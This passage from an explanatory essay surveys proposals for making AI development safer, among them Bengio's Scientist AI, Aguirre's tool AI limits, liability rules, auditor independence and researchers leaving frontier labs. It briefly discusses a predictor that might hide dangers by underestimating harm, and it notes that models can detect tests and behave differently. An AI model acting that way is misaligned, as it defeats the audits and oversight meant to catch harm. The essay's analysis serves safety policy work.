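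Goertzel can answer that a network of services does not need to train one enormous model. But many of the services would probably rent the best model from a large company, whose training would then shape the network too. People who buy tokens may also want a profit as much as shareholders do. A network without an owner protects users from an owner's purposes, but it may leave nobody able to switch off a dangerous service.

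### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from "market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that it had raised about $35 million from donors by May 2026. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. This is a little over US$200 million, about a fifth of what investors gave LeCun's AMI Labs. LawZero would need billions to train a model as large as the leading ones.

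Funding from the Canadian and German governments brings back one of the pressures LawZero wanted to avoid. In LawZero's announcement, both countries' ministers talk about technological sovereignty as well as safety. LawZero will build its computing centre in Canada and open an office in Berlin. A government that wants its own AI industry could lose patience with research that produces no products, as DARPA's directors did in the 1970s. Having two government funders offers some protection, because neither can set the agenda alone.

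### How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to predict and explain the world. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent must have intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would act only by answering questions. A weather model is a familiar example of a system that makes predictions without having goals.

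The difficulty is that people's writing is full of their goals, and language models learn to imitate it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how they would avoid this:

1. **Label the evidence.** Software rewrites most text as a record that somebody said something. It states only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts.
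2. **Learn probabilities.** A neural network, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence. A second component suggests hidden causes that might explain the evidence, such as a fact, a mistake or a motive for lying.
3. **Keep consequences out of training.** Developers never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. They may record the outcome as evidence for a later model.
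4. **Check before acting.** Separate code asks the Predictor how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high.

*AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the labelling with a company that says its product is safe. Scientist AI would record that the company said so and judge the product's safety separately. Suppose 90% of similar products are safe, and companies call their products safe 99% of the time when this is true and 90% of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this product is safe is then

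0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91.

The company's claim has therefore raised the probability by only one point. A system that imitated the company would simply have repeated the claim.

The final check compares the odds of harm if the system gives its answer with the odds if it says nothing. If *p* is the probability of harm with the answer and *q* the probability without it, the system stays silent when

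ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] > α,

where people set the limit α. If an answer would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block it.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that hides dangers. To help bring about a complicated disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in many answers, in a coordinated way. Few of the possible Predictors do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. The paper proves that

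probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. But nobody has measured either number for a real system, so the strength of the proof depends on an informal argument that both are small. Bengio and colleagues have also specified what the labelling software must do, but they have not yet supplied a finished method.

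Critics are most likely to challenge *C*. Developers choose a network because it predicts well, and a network that predicts people well has to represent their plans and deceptions internally. Bengio and colleagues reply that representing a liar is different from lying, but they accept that a network might have beliefs that don't appear in its output. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent built around the Predictor.

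*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that only reads will fall behind systems that experiment, because scientists learn about causes by intervening in the world. Scientist AI could suggest experiments for people to run and learn from the results in its next round of training, though this would be slower. The post also points out that a question about curing cancer might produce a plan that includes building an agent. The final check is supposed to catch such answers, but it would do so only if the Predictor recognised the danger.

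Buyers want agents, as Branwen expected, and Bengio now has a plan for building them. A developer could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's aim without causing harm, and the agent would then take the best one. The published proof covers only the Predictor, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can make such an agent safe. If so, Scientist AI would have a much larger market.

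Scientist AI can use transformers, ordinary chips and most of the text that current models are trained on, because it mainly changes the format of the data and the aim of training. LawZero can therefore test the idea cheaply by training small models with the current method and the new one on the same data. If the new method produces models that are equally capable and more honest, a large company could adopt it. Bengio thinks companies have not tried it because competition keeps them busy making small improvements to what they already sell.

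### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would have governments rule out the most dangerous designs. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would forbid systems that match or exceed top human ability on all three until developers can show that they are controllable, and allow "tool AI", which lacks at least one of them:

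| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed under existing safety rules |
| Modest personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed, with care |
| Expert that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed, with care |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden without strong proof of control |

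Aguirre would enforce this partly with a limit on computing. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total, or run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second, which by his conversion is roughly the work of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors would have few companies to watch, because one firm makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips. Builders of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. The rules would apply to every company at once, so no company would fall behind its rivals by obeying them.

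No government has adopted these limits, although European law already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Adopting the limits would mean giving up any benefits that only a full AGI could provide. Aguirre expects these to be surprisingly few, but accepts that some cures would come later.

The limit would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, in five years 10²⁷ operations would achieve as much as 10²⁹ do now, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

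More basically, the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an agent. His suggestions include training models that plan poorly and building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. These might have worked better in early 2025. Companies now sell general models that carry out long tasks on their own, so a government that adopted the plan might have to take products away from people who depend on them.

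### Speeding up protective work

Funders can try to change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this idea, differential technological development, in 2002. Even if nobody can prevent a dangerous technology, people will be safer if the protection against it arrives first. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes three kinds of protective technology: those that make a risky technology safer, those that limit the damage it can do, and those that replace it with a safer way of getting the same benefits. In AI, examples might be a method for detecting deception, software that repairs security flaws, and Scientist AI.

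Governments have begun to fund such work on a small scale. Britain's research agency ARIA, for example, set aside £59 million for a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

Funders may not be able to tell in advance which research will protect people. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human preferences in 2017 partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used it to make InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, whose success attracted much of the money now funding the race to build AGI. A funder in 2017 could reasonably have called this work protective, and people still disagree about whether it was.

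A funder does not need to be certain, however. If a good choice brings a benefit *B*, a bad one does harm *H*, and the funder is right with probability *p*, the grants do good on average when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

To do more good than harm, a funder has to be right more than half the time if its mistakes do as much harm as its successes do good, and more than three quarters of the time if its mistakes do three times as much. Some choices are easier than others. A charity or government would do better to fund a test that catches a model lying than a method that makes a model more obedient. The test adds little to what the model can do, and companies will pay for the method anyway because it makes the model easier to sell.

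### Buyers, courts and regulators

Other proposals would leave companies in charge but change what is profitable. A government could refuse to buy any agent that fails an independent test of whether it stays within its permissions. The test would be cheap, and private buyers could use the results. The American government has already set standards for models' behaviour. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order also shows that a standard may reflect the politics of whoever is in office. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can also use its purchases to remove restrictions. Suppliers may respond to a standard by making a special version for the government, like Anthropic's Claude Gov, unless the standard also covers the models they sell to everyone else.

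Lawmakers and courts could also make liability stricter. New European rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, make producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could make companies pay extra for small accidents that might have been catastrophes. If an accident did $10 million of damage and had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, the company would pay an extra $100 million. Courts would have to guess that chance, and two experts' estimates might differ by a factor of 100. Even if the court's guess were low, the company would pay something for a risk that it can now ignore.

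American regulators and campaigners are relying on existing law for now. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI broke consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers under California's unfair business practices law. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

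### The audits in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check.

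An agreement that covers six large companies may stop each of them from buying too little checking, as firms do in Pinter's model. But an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

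The six companies could copy this arrangement at very little cost. AI auditors would still have a harder job than auditors who measure chimney smoke, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

### Changing the company's legal duties

An American company can also change what its directors owe to shareholders by becoming a public benefit corporation. Its directors must then balance shareholders' financial benefit, normally their main concern, against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit business became one in October 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

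The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a stronger condition before letting OpenAI restructure. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The restructuring also removed the cap on what investors could earn, which gave them more to gain from growth, while the condition limited the directors' power to pursue that growth unsafely.

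Changing a company's legal form costs little, but it can also be easy to undo. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had quietly given up its status as a benefit corporation by May 2024. Benefit corporation status also leaves directors free to put profit first whenever they think the balance of interests favours it, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them over it. OpenAI's Foundation is a better safeguard because it can replace the company's directors. However, most of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would have had to overrule a board they belonged to.

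### Refusing military money

Researchers can decline military funding. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explains in *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?* that he turns it down because he believes in settling conflicts without violence. In the late 1970s he was studying how people form mental maps of places. By his account, the only funder he could find was DARPA, which was interested in cruise missiles that could navigate on their own. He moved to medical reasoning and built his career on civilian grants.

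His refusal redirected his own research, but DARPA could give the money to somebody else. Refusal would affect the field more if many people with a scarce skill joined in, and surveys suggest that their willingness depends on the project. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. A 2020 report by Catherine Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed 160 American AI professionals and found that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. A general boycott therefore looks unlikely, though the Pentagon might struggle to hire the best people for some weapons. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what people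 would do with a job at stake.

### Whether to leave the leading laboratories

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers in October to leave the companies that train the most advanced models. He argues that safety work there does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready for release. Nonprofits such as his own also need the staff.

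Several researchers had already left. Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports his view that colleagues at Anthropic stay because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Days later, two safety researchers said they had left Google DeepMind. One, Josh Engels, had joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI in February over advertising, warning that the company would have an incentive to exploit the fears and secrets people had confided to ChatGPT, as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports.

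Bengio accepts that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares much of Coxon's fear but remains at the company. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and says Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan that would make superintelligence safe.

The effect of leaving depends on a person's job. A company that loses someone like Coxon has less help in making models more powerful, but if it loses a safety researcher, the next model may come out just as soon with less testing. Bengio aims his appeal at the people who care most about safety, so it could also reduce their share of the remaining staff. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers put safety first and half of them left, their share would fall from 30% to 18%. Those who stayed would find it harder to win an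 argument about delaying a release, or to threaten a walkout as employees did to bring Altman back.

Leaving makes most sense for people who have little influence inside their company and a useful job to go to. Engels can still test the companies' models at METR, and someone who joins LawZero adds to a small staff. People who could stop a dangerous release, and are willing to resign publicly if the company overrules them, have the best reason to stay.

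### Which diagnosis each proposal assumes

Each proposal relies on a view of what is wrong with the present research environment, although some would be useful under more than one.

| Proposal | View it mainly assumes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public laboratories | Industry settled too early | Companies will not pay to test enough other designs |
| Public computing centres | AI inherits its funders' purposes | Different owners would choose different uses |
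| Decentralised networks | AI inherits its funders' purposes | No single owner could set the goals |
| LawZero and Scientist AI | Competition selects for risky systems | Rivals keep building agents, so somebody must develop an alternative and a check on them |
| Tool AI and computing limits | Competition selects for risky systems | Only a rule for everyone removes the advantage of taking risks |
| Differential technological development | Competition selects for risky systems | Protective work will arrive too late without extra money |
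| Procurement standards | The market can produce controllable AI | Developers will supply what buyers demand |
| Liability and audits | The market can produce controllable AI | Companies will be careful once harm costs them money and buyers can see faults |
| Public benefit companies | AI inherits its funders' purposes | Directors need legal protection from investors' aims |
| Refusing military money | AI inherits its funders' purposes | Military money leads to military uses |
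| Leaving leading laboratories | Competition selects for risky systems | Good intentions inside a company cannot slow the race |
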